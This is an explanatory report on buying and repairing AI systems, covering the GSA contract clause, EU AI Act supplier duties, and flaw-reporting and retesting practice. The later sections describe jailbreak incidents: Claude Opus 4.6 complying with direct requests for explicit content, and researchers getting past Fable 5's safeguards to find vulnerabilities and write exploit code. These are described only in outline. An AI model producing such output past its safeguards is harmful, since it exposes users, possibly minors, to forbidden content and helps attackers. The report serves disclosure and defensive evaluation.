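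In June, GSA published a second draft that scaled back the broad licence. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft also gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before termination for cause. GSA issued the final clause in late September as a "class deviation", a policy that an agency can apply before it completes formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause took effect on October 19 and that contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts.

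| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity; most of the neutrality language is gone |
| Government's own tests | Bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors | The same |
| Suspension | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | At any time |
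| Changes that make the model worse | Notice within seven days of identifying the change | Notice within seven days |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

The clause is broader than M-26-04 because it includes a right to test for safety. Under the March draft, the government's test questions were its own data, and it did not have to show them to the vendor. Keeping the questions secret prevents a vendor from training its model on them, but it also makes failures harder to fix. An agency could show the vendor some of the questions the model failed and keep the rest for a retest.

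The seven-day notice offers limited protection because the change may already be in use when the notice arrives. Suppose an agency's chatbot answers 50,000 questions a week and an update raises the share of wrong answers from 1% to 2%. The public could receive 500 additional wrong answers before the vendor has to tell anyone. The vendor also has to report only "material" changes, and it will usually be the first to decide whether a change is material. Agencies therefore need to run their own regular tests.

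Contractors must report a material violation of GSA's AI contract clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause also overrides any conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button.

### Sellers that don't control the model

Agencies often buy AI from resellers or from software companies that build on someone else's model. Suppose one of these software companies supplies a chatbot for flood victims, and the chatbot gives false information about who qualifies for aid. The company can change its own product, but it can't retrain a model that it can access only through an API.

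Vought recognises that a reseller's information and its ability to change the product depend on the developer's cooperation. M-26-04 tells agencies to "consider these nuances" but doesn't explain how. It doesn't specify whether a reseller has refused to correct a failure when the developer has rejected its request for a fix.

GSA's March draft made the contractor responsible for any other company whose AI it supplied. The June draft passed duties along the whole supply chain, including to companies that might not be party to the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). More than 75 comments followed, many of them critical. Palantir, a software company, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything another company's model does (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry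 concerns, comments show*). Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, objected that the June draft put duties on developers of open models who might never handle government data. PSC (2026), a contractors' trade group, welcomed several of the June changes but called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

Palantir's objection is strong for the model's weights but weaker for the rest of the system, because a platform company chooses which models to offer and can test them before selling them. A company that bears no responsibility for a model's failures has less reason to choose carefully. An agency could reasonably expect a reseller to disclose its own changes, pass on complaints and offer a second model, without expecting it to retrain the first.

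The final clause comes close to this. The contractor remains responsible for implementing it and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. The duties extend only to subcontractors that handle government data, so a provider that hosts its own model would normally be covered, but a developer that only publishes weights probably wouldn't be. In that case, nobody upstream of the contractor would have to repair the model, though the contractor would have the weights and could try to fix the fault itself.

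Vendors reacted more mildly to the final clause. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw "many improvements" but thought several parts could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

### What a private firm could copy

The furniture retailer can't dictate terms the way GSA can, but *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers combine notice of changes, access to the next model and tests run by the buyer, as the clause does. These terms work best together because advance notice that a model will be withdrawn is of little use to a firm that can't yet test its replacement.

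In the March draft, GSA asked vendors to make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days before replacing a major version, and 15 days before replacing a minor one. Thirty days would probably give the retailer time to repeat its 900 test conversations, fix a problem and test again, while 15 might be enough for only one round of testing.

A large provider could agree to some of these terms at little cost, because it can send the same notice to every customer and run both versions for all of them. It could also name a contact for reporting failures. The retailer is much less likely to get a clause that overrides the provider's standard commercial terms or a promise to pay for removing the system. Federal demand may help the retailer, because a vendor that builds testing tools for agencies can offer them to other customers.

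The retailer needs a contractual right to stop paying for a hosted model more than a right to suspend it, because it can stop using the model by not sending messages. If it has committed to spend $5,000 a month for a year and finds a serious fault after four months, leaving could cost it $40,000. It should therefore ask for release from the remaining payments if the provider refuses to correct a confirmed failure. The contract should define that failure in terms of the retailer's own product. For a refund agent, telling customers that a declined refund is on its way is a much more serious failure than a lack of political neutrality.

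The retailer is more likely to get such a term if it buys a finished agent from a small software company, which needs the business more and controls the prompt and the connection to the payment software. The retailer should ask what the provider has promised that company, because the company can pass on only the warnings it receives.

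## The EU's duty on suppliers to assist makers of high-risk systems

A private contract gives the furniture retailer only as much help as its supplier agrees to provide. The EU's AI Act makes some of that help compulsory for "high-risk" systems. The makers of these systems have to meet strict requirements, and Article 25 obliges the companies that supply them with AI to help them do so. The refund agent isn't high-risk, so this obligation doesn't apply to it. But the retailer might also buy a tool that ranks job applicants, and such a tool is high-risk.

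A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. The Act uses the term "provider" for the company legally responsible for a system, even if another company developed the model inside it. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and make the system suitably accurate. Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks it against these requirements.

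### How a customer becomes the legal provider

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page gives three ways in which a company can become the provider of a high-risk system that it didn't originally make:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although the companies can divide the obligations differently by contract.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
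- It changes the intended purpose of some other system, which makes that system high-risk.

A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its human resources department later uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Together these changes would probably be substantial. According to the paper, it is harder to classify smaller changes, such as using the tool for every advertised job or adjusting the scoring weights through the vendor's settings.

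The third route matters most for language models, because a general assistant has no single purpose. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on such an assistant becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it doesn't change the assistant. An employer might even become a provider by accident. Suppose the retailer licenses an assistant for all its staff, and the human resources department begins using it to summarise CVs and compare applicants' skills. CERRE considers it unclear whether such use makes an employer a provider. The retailer could argue that the assistant only does preparatory work, which can take a system out of the high-risk category, but the authorities might disagree. Until the rules are clearer, the retailer could tell staff not to use the assistant to compare applicants.

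### What the original provider owes

Once a customer has become the provider, the original provider is no longer legally responsible for that particular system. But it must cooperate closely with the new provider and give it the information, technical access and other help that it needs to comply. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 to specify that this includes, where relevant:

- enough technical documentation to assess whether the system meets a provider's obligations
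- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

Unlike Annex XII, this list expressly covers failures, so the original provider has to disclose the relevant faults it knows about. It can still protect its trade secrets.

The original provider can also avoid the whole duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The Act doesn't prescribe a form for this, so a sentence in the terms of use might be enough. CERRE asks whether the provider should also have to add technical safeguards that enforce the restriction.

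Under the exclusion, a customer that ignores the restriction and builds a recruitment tool anyway has no right to the original provider's help. It still becomes the tool's provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider may never find out, because the Act doesn't appear to require the customer to tell it.

### The written agreement

Article 25(4) applies to companies that supply part of a high-risk system, such as a model, a tool or a service. The supplier and the system's provider must specify in a written agreement the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance". This assistance must enable the provider to comply fully with the Act, judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art. The 2026 amendment added AI models by name to the list of covered supplies.

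Unlike the amended rule for original providers, Article 25(4) has no list of minimum contents. It also sets no deadline for answering a request and offers no solution if the two companies can't agree.

Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. For example, a programmer who publishes free software for converting CVs to plain text has no duty to assist a company that uses it in a recruitment tool. The exemption doesn't cover a company that publishes a language model's weights, even though that company may not know who has downloaded them.

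### A recruitment tool built on another company's assistant

Suppose a small software company builds a recruitment tool on a general assistant, whose maker uses a model from a third company. A furniture retailer then buys the tool.

| Company | Product or role | Has contracts with | Knows about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Language model | Assistant company | Training and tests of the model |
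| Assistant company | Model with a system prompt and filters | Model company, recruitment company | Its prompt and filters, and whatever the model company has told it |
| Recruitment company | Tool that ranks applicants | Assistant company, retailer | Its instructions to the assistant, and its own tests |
| Retailer | Uses the tool, so it is the Act's "deployer" | Recruitment company | Its applicants, and how the people it hired turned out |

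The recruitment company is the legal provider of the tool. It tests the tool with 2,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. The tool ranks the man higher in 300 pairs and the woman higher in 200, and scores the rest equally. If the tool had no gender bias, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 100,000 tests.

The recruitment company has found a fault but doesn't know whether it comes from the model, the assistant's system prompt or its own instructions. It rewrites its instructions and gets the same result. It then asks the assistant company whether the system prompt affects how the assistant judges people, and whether anyone has tested the underlying model with similar pairs of CVs.

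The assistant company can answer the first question. It can answer the second only if the model company has shared such results, and the EU's documentation form has no field for them. The request will probably go no further, because Article 25(4) covers agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, not agreements between suppliers. The assistant company's contract with the model company may include no promises about recruitment, or may bar it from sharing results. If the model company has signed the Code of Practice, the assistant company could make a request under the Code's 14-day rule, but the model company may never have run such a test.

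The recruitment company could also write to the model company directly. On a literal reading of Article 25(4), the model company must make a written agreement with the recruitment company because it supplies a model used in a high-risk system. But the two have never dealt with each other, and the recruitment company may not know which model the assistant uses.

If the assistant company's terms exclude high-risk uses, the recruitment company loses the right to receive help as a new provider. CERRE finds it unclear whether the company can still demand help under Article 25(4), which has no such exclusion.

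A government inspector might learn more about the model than the recruitment company can. Because different companies made the model and the tool, a national authority would generally supervise the tool, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises the model. Under the Code's transparency chapter, reproduced in the Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), an authority checking the tool can ask the AI Office to obtain parts of the model's documentation, which might include how the model company checked its training data for bias. The authority must keep these parts confidential, so it may be unable to share them with the company it is inspecting.

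### Schnurr's proposals

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a second paper for CERRE, compares two ways for the recruitment company to get information. The recruitment company could make a separate agreement with every supplier, including the model company. Or each company could deal only with its direct suppliers, which would then ask their own suppliers.

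Schnurr thinks that the wording of Article 25(4) favours separate agreements but that these are often impossible in practice. For instance, an AI agent may look something up on a website while working. The website's owner can't sign an agreement about the high-risk system if it doesn't know the system is using the site. Passing requests along the chain avoids this problem because it relies on existing contracts. But Article 25(4) barely covers what suppliers owe one another, so Schnurr wants the AI Office to clarify how the duty passes up the chain.

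The paper goes further and recommends that a supplier should have duties under Article 25(4) only if it has a direct contract with the high-risk provider about that system. The model company would then owe the recruitment company nothing directly. A developer that only publishes weights would probably owe nothing either, even though the Act deliberately excludes general-purpose models from the open-source exemption. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, but an assistant company that advertised its product to recruiters couldn't rely on a disclaimer to avoid helping them.

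Even a supplier with duties wouldn't have to answer every question. According to Schnurr, a request is legitimate only if the provider needs the information to meet a specific obligation and the state of the art makes it reasonable to expect an answer. The provider can ask for more about a component that strongly affects the system's risks. The recruitment company could ask a great deal about the assistant that reads the CVs, but very little about the service that emails the invitations. A request for all of a supplier's safety tests would probably be too broad. A request for the results of paired-CV tests on the version in use, to document the tool's accuracy for men and women, would be much more likely to be legitimate.

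Schnurr also suggests what suppliers may need to provide for particular obligations, as a starting point for discussion:

| Provider's obligation | What it may need from a supplier |
|---|---|
| Manage risks | The component's intended purpose, the risks found, the measures taken against them and the scope of testing |
| Govern data | Types and quality of the data, known gaps and the results of bias checks |
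| Ensure accuracy, robustness and security | Average performance, how it varies and what makes it worse, how the supplier measured it, known faults and vulnerabilities |
| Keep logs | Whether the supplier records the system's requests, and access to those records if there may be a risk |
| Monitor the system after sale | Notice of significant changes, new risks and available fixes |
| Report serious incidents | Quick answers during an investigation, and news of incidents in other systems that use the same component |

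How a supplier shares this information would depend on its sensitivity. It could publish general facts, share performance results under a confidentiality agreement, and show the most sensitive material only to an authority or a trusted third party. Article 25(4) requires the supplier to help the provider, so the law would need some clarification before informing an authority could satisfy that duty. Suppliers should also announce updates without waiting to be asked.

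The paper also recommends that contracts cover what happens if a supplier can't or won't deliver, and that the AI Office publish guidance with realistic examples. The guidance should apply across industries and countries, and could start from the EU's model documentation form.

Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the project, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the content. Microsoft sells an assistant that uses OpenAI's models and also hosts other companies' models, so a narrow duty on suppliers would suit it. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and requiring contracts between companies that don't know about each other is plainly impractical. Requests should therefore go along the chain, and the model company should not be allowed to ignore one that reaches it that way.

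### When a high-risk system fails

Suppose the rules are in force and the retailer notices that the tool nearly always ranks women below men with similar experience. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, if the retailer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool. It must also inform the national authority and either the recruitment company or the distributor without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the recruitment company immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

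The retailer therefore needs a way to manage without the tool. If 400 applications are waiting and an employee needs four minutes to read each one, reading them all will take about 27 hours. The retailer must also keep any of the tool's logs that it controls for at least six months, which will help it show what went wrong.

The recruitment company has a stricter duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider with reason to believe that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must also inform the authorities and investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem.

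Neither article obliges the model company to repair its model. Schnurr points out that the Act's rules on serious incidents don't separately require suppliers to help with an investigation either, so any such duty has to come from Article 25(4). The recruitment company may not be able to see the logs the model company keeps. It can switch the tool off the same day, but may wait much longer for a repair.

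The recruitment company could instead move to an assistant that uses a different model. But CERRE lists replacing the underlying model as a change that might be substantial, and if it is, the tool would need a new conformity assessment. The company can reduce this risk by planning for a second model in the original assessment. This would require more testing before launch, but the company would have a replacement when it needs one quickly.

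### Postponed rules and missing guidance

None of these duties on suppliers, providers and deployers of high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the delay covers the whole part of the Act containing Articles 20, 25 and 26.

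EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces a rule that exempts high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The retailer could therefore buy a recruitment tool launched in November 2027 whose maker has none of these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

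The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one, on quality management.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk in May 2026. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines do not cover what a supplier has to provide. In June, the AI Office was still working on guidance about suppliers' responsibilities and substantial modifications, according to CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

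The AI Office may write voluntary model terms for the agreements under Article 25(4), but it doesn't appear to have published any. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* are for public bodies that buy AI. The version for high-risk systems, in the Commission's *Procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), carries a disclaimer that it isn't an official Commission position. Private companies can consult SCL AI Group's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), a lawyers' template with sections on third-party suppliers, suspension and termination.

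The recruitment company needn't wait for official terms. Besides the notice of changes and release from payments that any firm buying a hosted model should seek, its agreement with the assistant company could require:

- the name and exact version of the underlying model
- any test results relevant to ranking people, with the number of trials and failures
- access to a test version of the assistant, and to relevant logs when the tool fails
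- a promise to pass questions to the model company and report its answer or refusal

### Will suppliers refuse high-risk customers?

Schnurr worries that suppliers who find the duty uncertain or excessive will avoid high-risk uses, including valuable ones in medicine. A supplier can do this easily if adding a sentence to its terms is enough. Suppose it has 2,000 customers that make high-risk systems, and each sends 20 questions a year that take half an hour each to answer. Answering them would take 20,000 hours a year, the work of about 12 full-time employees. A supplier that earns little from these customers might prefer to exclude them.

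But if the duty is too weak, small companies will be legally responsible for models they can't inspect or repair. Schnurr acknowledges this problem too. A contract may not solve it when one side has much more power and information, and voluntary cooperation may fail when a serious incident makes it most necessary. The people harmed would include job applicants, who have no contract with the suppliers.

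The duty isn't in force, so nobody can yet show which problem will be worse. But a refusal before launch does less damage, because the recruitment company can look for another supplier or decide not to build the tool. If a supplier accepts high-risk customers and then won't help, the company may not find out until the tool has wrongly rejected hundreds of people.

The AI Office should therefore reduce the work needed to meet the duty, while making it hard for suppliers to escape the duty once they have accepted such customers. If a standard document answered 15 of the 20 questions, the supplier in the example would need about three employees instead of 12. It would then have less reason to refuse such customers, and its staff would have more time for questions about particular products.

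Some suppliers will probably refuse anyway, and their customers may turn to models they can download. With a downloaded model, the recruitment company could try to correct the fault itself through further training, if it had the expertise. Before buying such a tool, the retailer should ask to see the maker's agreements with its suppliers. If none covers faults in the model, the retailer should plan for the tool to be unavailable for a long time after a serious failure.

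## A failure reported in a model still on sale: Claude Opus 4.6 in August 2026

The EU's duties on suppliers don't apply yet, and they wouldn't cover the furniture retailer's refund agent. If the model behind the agent has a fault, the retailer has to rely on its contract, the provider's willingness to help and whatever fixes it can make itself. In August 2026, news sites reported that Claude Opus 4.6, then six months old, readily wrote sexual content that Anthropic forbids. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced a fix.

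### Ten requests, ten failures

According to Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026), Opus 4.6 complied with all ten direct requests for explicit sexual content. An independent researcher in Britain had also developed a method for getting Claude models to produce such content, and it worked in five tests. Newer versions, from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5, resisted the method. The researcher alerted Anthropic by email and through its bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting faults, but reportedly got only automated replies.

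Many firms were still using the model. On one day in August, OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, recorded about 1.17 million requests to Opus 4.6. Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure Foundry and Google Cloud also sell it. Firms often stay on an older model because they have already tested it. But as Scott points out in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*, they also keep faults that the newest version no longer has.

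Anthropic had explained in July that forbidden content ranges from benign to harmful, and that it sometimes responds to the mildest cases only by monitoring them more closely. It also said that sexual or romantic use makes up less than 0.1% of conversations, and that failures of this kind don't prove that the model is equally weak on cyberattacks or biological weapons. The last point is reasonable, since Anthropic has built separate filters for some of the most dangerous subjects. The 0.1% figure is less reassuring, because 0.1% of 1.17 million requests in a day would be more than 1,000. This comparison is inexact, since Anthropic's figure counts conversations, which can each contain many requests.

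The model complied with all ten requests, which is enough to show that the fault is common. If it complied with such requests less than 74% of the time, it would comply with all ten in fewer than one test in twenty. This finding applies only to requests like those ten, and a system prompt could change the result.

The finding is compatible with the 99.64% rate of harmless responses in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic used about 6,000 prompts in that test. If half of them broke its rules, a 0.36% failure rate on that half would be about 11 failures, so the model could have failed all ten prompts on a single subject and still scored 99.64%. The retailer would need separate results for each subject to notice such a fault.

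A refund agent that writes erotica would embarrass the retailer, and some of its users may be children. Begeek reports that Colorado recently passed a law requiring operators of conversational AI to estimate users' ages and to prevent explicit content when they know the user is a minor. That law may not cover a shop's refund agent, but the retailer would want to avoid a court case over the question.

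### A report that someone can act on

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 authors for a standard flaw report. The report would identify the system, give the times of the tests, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policy it breaks, and include tags that help the recipient decide how urgent the flaw is. For a flaw in a model's output, they also recommend stating how often it appears.

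Suppose a shopper posts a screenshot of the refund agent writing explicit content. The retailer's developer sends ten direct requests in each of four set-ups, with these invented results:

| Set-up | Explicit replies | What the retailer learns |
|---|---|---|
| The live agent, on Opus 4.6 through a cloud host | 10 of 10 | It can reproduce the fault |
| Same model and host, without the retailer's prompt or tools | 10 of 10 | Its own prompt isn't the cause |
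| Opus 4.6 directly from Anthropic, without the prompt or tools | 10 of 10 | The host isn't the cause |
| Opus 5 through the same host, with the prompt and tools | 0 of 10 | A newer version may avoid the fault |

The retailer can then write something like: "Claude Opus 4.6, high effort, August 26, 2.00 to 3.10 pm. Ten direct requests for explicit content produced ten explicit replies, with and without our system prompt, through our cloud host and through your API. This breaks your usage policy. Our users may include minors. We attach the requests, replies and prompt." An engineer at Anthropic could check this in a few minutes. If the retailer wrote only "your AI is writing porn", the engineer would have to work out which model, prompt and host the retailer was using.

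The retailer should ask Anthropic for permission before running these tests, because the requests break Anthropic's usage policy and could get the retailer suspended. Longpre and Appel want providers to promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow published rules. They also want a reporting system that, unlike a company email address, lets the researcher and the provider work on the problem together.

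### Why one flaw may need several reports

Anthropic runs Opus 4.6 on some platforms, including its own API and Microsoft Foundry. Amazon runs it on Bedrock, and Google runs one of the two versions on Google Cloud. If Anthropic fixed the failure by adding a filter to the platforms it runs, Bedrock customers might not get it. The retailer should therefore send its report to both Anthropic and its cloud host, and ask each what it plans to do.

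Other models may have the same flaw. Begeek names two more Claude models still available, Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5. Longpre and Appel point out that flaws often carry over to similar systems from other companies, but researchers tend to tell only one developer, if they tell anyone. They propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive reports and pass them to every affected company.

The drawback is that more people would know about a flaw before anyone had fixed it. That matters for a new way of breaking into computers, but much less for the ten direct requests, because anyone who wants explicit content will think of asking for it. A coordination centre could share simple failures like these widely and restrict attack methods to the few engineers who need them.

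### Routes to repair

The retailer has options besides waiting for Anthropic to fix the model. The times below are rough estimates for a small firm, except those for Anthropic's own fixes, which are based on real examples.

| Route | Who can do it | How fast | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's fix | Provider, sometimes with the host | About a day to restore an earlier version, as with GPT-4o; weeks for a new filter | Harmless requests that the new filter blocks |
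| Newer version | Deploying firm, if its host offers one | A day to switch, a week or two to validate | Prompts, settings and behaviour that the product relies on |
| Version pinning | Deploying firm | At once | Nothing new, but existing faults remain |
| Extra instructions or filters | Deploying firm | Hours to days | Harmless conversations, speed |
| Fine-tuning | A firm with the weights, or a customer whose provider offers it | Weeks | Safeguards in the original model |
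| Another provider | Deploying firm | Weeks, or hours if it has already validated a second model | Prompts and connections to other software |
| Withdrawal | Deploying firm, host or provider | Minutes | The whole service |

It isn't clear whether Anthropic still intends to improve Opus 4.6. In August, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* page listed the model as "Active (legacy)" and suggested moving to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines an active model as fully supported and recommended, and a legacy model as one that will receive no more updates. In early December, *Model deprecations* listed Opus 4.6 as active, without the legacy label. A retailer relying on that page might expect a repair, but one relying on the *Claude Opus 4.6* page wouldn't.

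The retailer could move to Opus 5, which cost the same as Opus 4.6 in August and resisted the researcher's method. But it would have to validate the new model, and its software might no longer work. For example, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards return an error if a customer changes "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. A firm that had set the temperature low to make refund decisions more consistent would have to remove the setting and check whether the decisions were still consistent.

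Pinning a model version protects a firm from bad updates but doesn't remove faults already in that version. The firm will also have to stop using it eventually. When Anthropic was about to retire two older models, the automation company Make warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using those models would fail.

A filter is often the quickest repair. Anthropic reports that its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which check both the request and the reply for harmful content, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The retailer can't expect a simple filter of its own to do as well. A filter that blocks a list of suggestive words may also block customers asking about a love seat or a lampshade in "nude". If the agent sends 50,000 replies a month and the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, staff would have to take over 250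 harmless conversations.

The refund agent has a narrow job, so the retailer could instead have a second, cheaper model check whether each message concerns an order. If it doesn't, the customer would get a fixed reply. This would also stop misuse that nobody has reported yet. The method wouldn't work for a general writing assistant, because its users may ask about almost anything.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen examples, such as explicit requests followed by polite refusals. This can weaken the model's other safeguards even when the examples are harmless, so the retailer would have to repeat all its other tests. That is rarely worth the effort for a fault that a filter can catch.

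The retailer could combine the faster routes. When it confirms the fault, it could switch the agent off, then bring it back the next day with the check on each message, and move to Opus 5 once that version has passed its tests.

### The June withdrawal

Two months earlier, a different flaw had led to a much faster response. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed.

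Anthropic received the order at 5.21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

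Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It said that no company can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. It later found that every model it tested, including Opus 4.6, could write the same demonstration code. The government's view is harder to assess because, according to Anthropic, the government's letter didn't include details of the concern.

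Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company repaired the fault. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. A firm that has validated only Fable 5 may therefore be giving customers some answers from a model it hasn't tested.

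The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry waited longer. Anthropic had withdrawn the models after only three days on sale, so few firms could have depended on them. Its other models stayed available. The same order against a model that firms had used for six months would have done far more damage.

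Anthropic thus repaired one flaw in under three weeks, with the government involved and its newest product off the market, while the researcher who reported the other got automated replies. It has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of harmful task it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
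- how easily someone else could find it

The fault in Opus 4.6 would probably score high on the last two criteria, because a direct request was enough to trigger it. It would score low on the first two, since people can easily find explicit content elsewhere and the fault concerns one subject. On this scale, Anthropic could reasonably rank it far below a flaw that helps attackers shut down a power grid. But the proposal grew out of concern about cyberattacks, and none of the four criteria depends on whether the user is a child. A retailer whose customers include teenagers would rank the fault much higher.

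Anthropic also announced a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, but it covers only those that concern cybersecurity in Fable 5. Longpre and Appel had criticised such limits and asked developers to accept reports of other safety flaws.

### How to check a repair

If Anthropic tells the retailer that it has fixed the fault, and the retailer repeats its ten requests without getting an explicit reply, something has almost certainly changed. Even at a failure rate of 74%, the lowest rate consistent with the first test, ten clean replies in a row would happen less than once in 700,000 such tests.

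Ten clean replies don't show that the fault has gone. By the formula for clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. With 300 clean replies, it falls to about 1%. If 1,000 people a year asked the agent for explicit content, those rates would mean 260 and ten explicit replies.

The retailer should write new requests, as for any retest. It could use 100 direct requests, 100 with unusual wording or in other languages, and 100 that come late in a long conversation about a sofa. If one group produces failures and the others don't, the provider has fixed only part of the problem. The retailer should assess each group separately, since 100 replies without a failure leave an upper bound of about 3% on that group's failure rate.

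Anthropic's figure of over 99% for Fable 5 should also be read with care, because it covers one reported technique. If exactly 1% of attempts got through, a user who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. That reassurance doesn't apply to explicit content, because a user needs only one reply to take a screenshot.

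The retest also has to check whether the fix makes the agent refuse more ordinary questions. If the agent wrongly refused three of 300 ordinary refund questions before the fix and refuses 12 of the same 300 afterwards, the new filter is probably blocking real customers, because a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The retailer then has to choose between losing those conversations and accepting some risk of explicit replies.

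The retailer doesn't need to keep the test small to save on fees. In August, Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so 300 conversations with 2,000 tokens in and 500 out would cost less than $7. An employee would need several hours to read the replies. Afterwards, the retailer can add a few of these requests to the messages it tests every week, in case the filter stops working unnoticed, as one of Anthropic's did.

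### What the contracts promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain no promise to repair a model. Customers get the service "as is", without a warranty that it is accurate or error-free, and have to judge for themselves whether its output suits their purpose. Anthropic may use their feedback "without obligation", so it probably doesn't even have to reply to a flaw report.

If a fault costs the retailer money, the retailer can recover little of it. Anthropic isn't liable for lost profits or the cost of a substitute, and its liability for other losses can't exceed what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A retailer that has spent $5,000 a month for four months could claim at most $20,000. It would first have to spend 45 days trying to settle the dispute informally, and then go to arbitration.

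Other clauses can make the retailer bear the consequences of the August fault. Anthropic can suspend a customer if any of the customer's users breaks the usage policy, as a shopper does by asking the refund agent for erotica. If a parent sued Anthropic over what a child had read, the retailer might have to pay for Anthropic's defence, and the limit on liability doesn't apply to that duty. The retailer could reply that the claim arose from Anthropic's own breach of contract or of the law, but that would be hard to prove because the contract contains so few promises about what the model will write.

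Anthropic can also suspend access when the law forbids it to provide the service, when the service is under attack, or when Anthropic's own supplier cuts it off. It must make reasonable efforts to give notice, but is not liable for the resulting losses. These terms would have covered the June withdrawal. The retailer's one useful right is to end the contract at any time, whereas Anthropic must give 30 days' notice.

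Separately from the contract, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It won't retire Opus 4.6 before February 5, 2027, and to retire it that day it would have to give notice by December 7, 2026. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own API. Customers who use a cloud platform have to look up the dates themselves, and Amazon Bedrock and Google set their own retirement dates for the versions they run.

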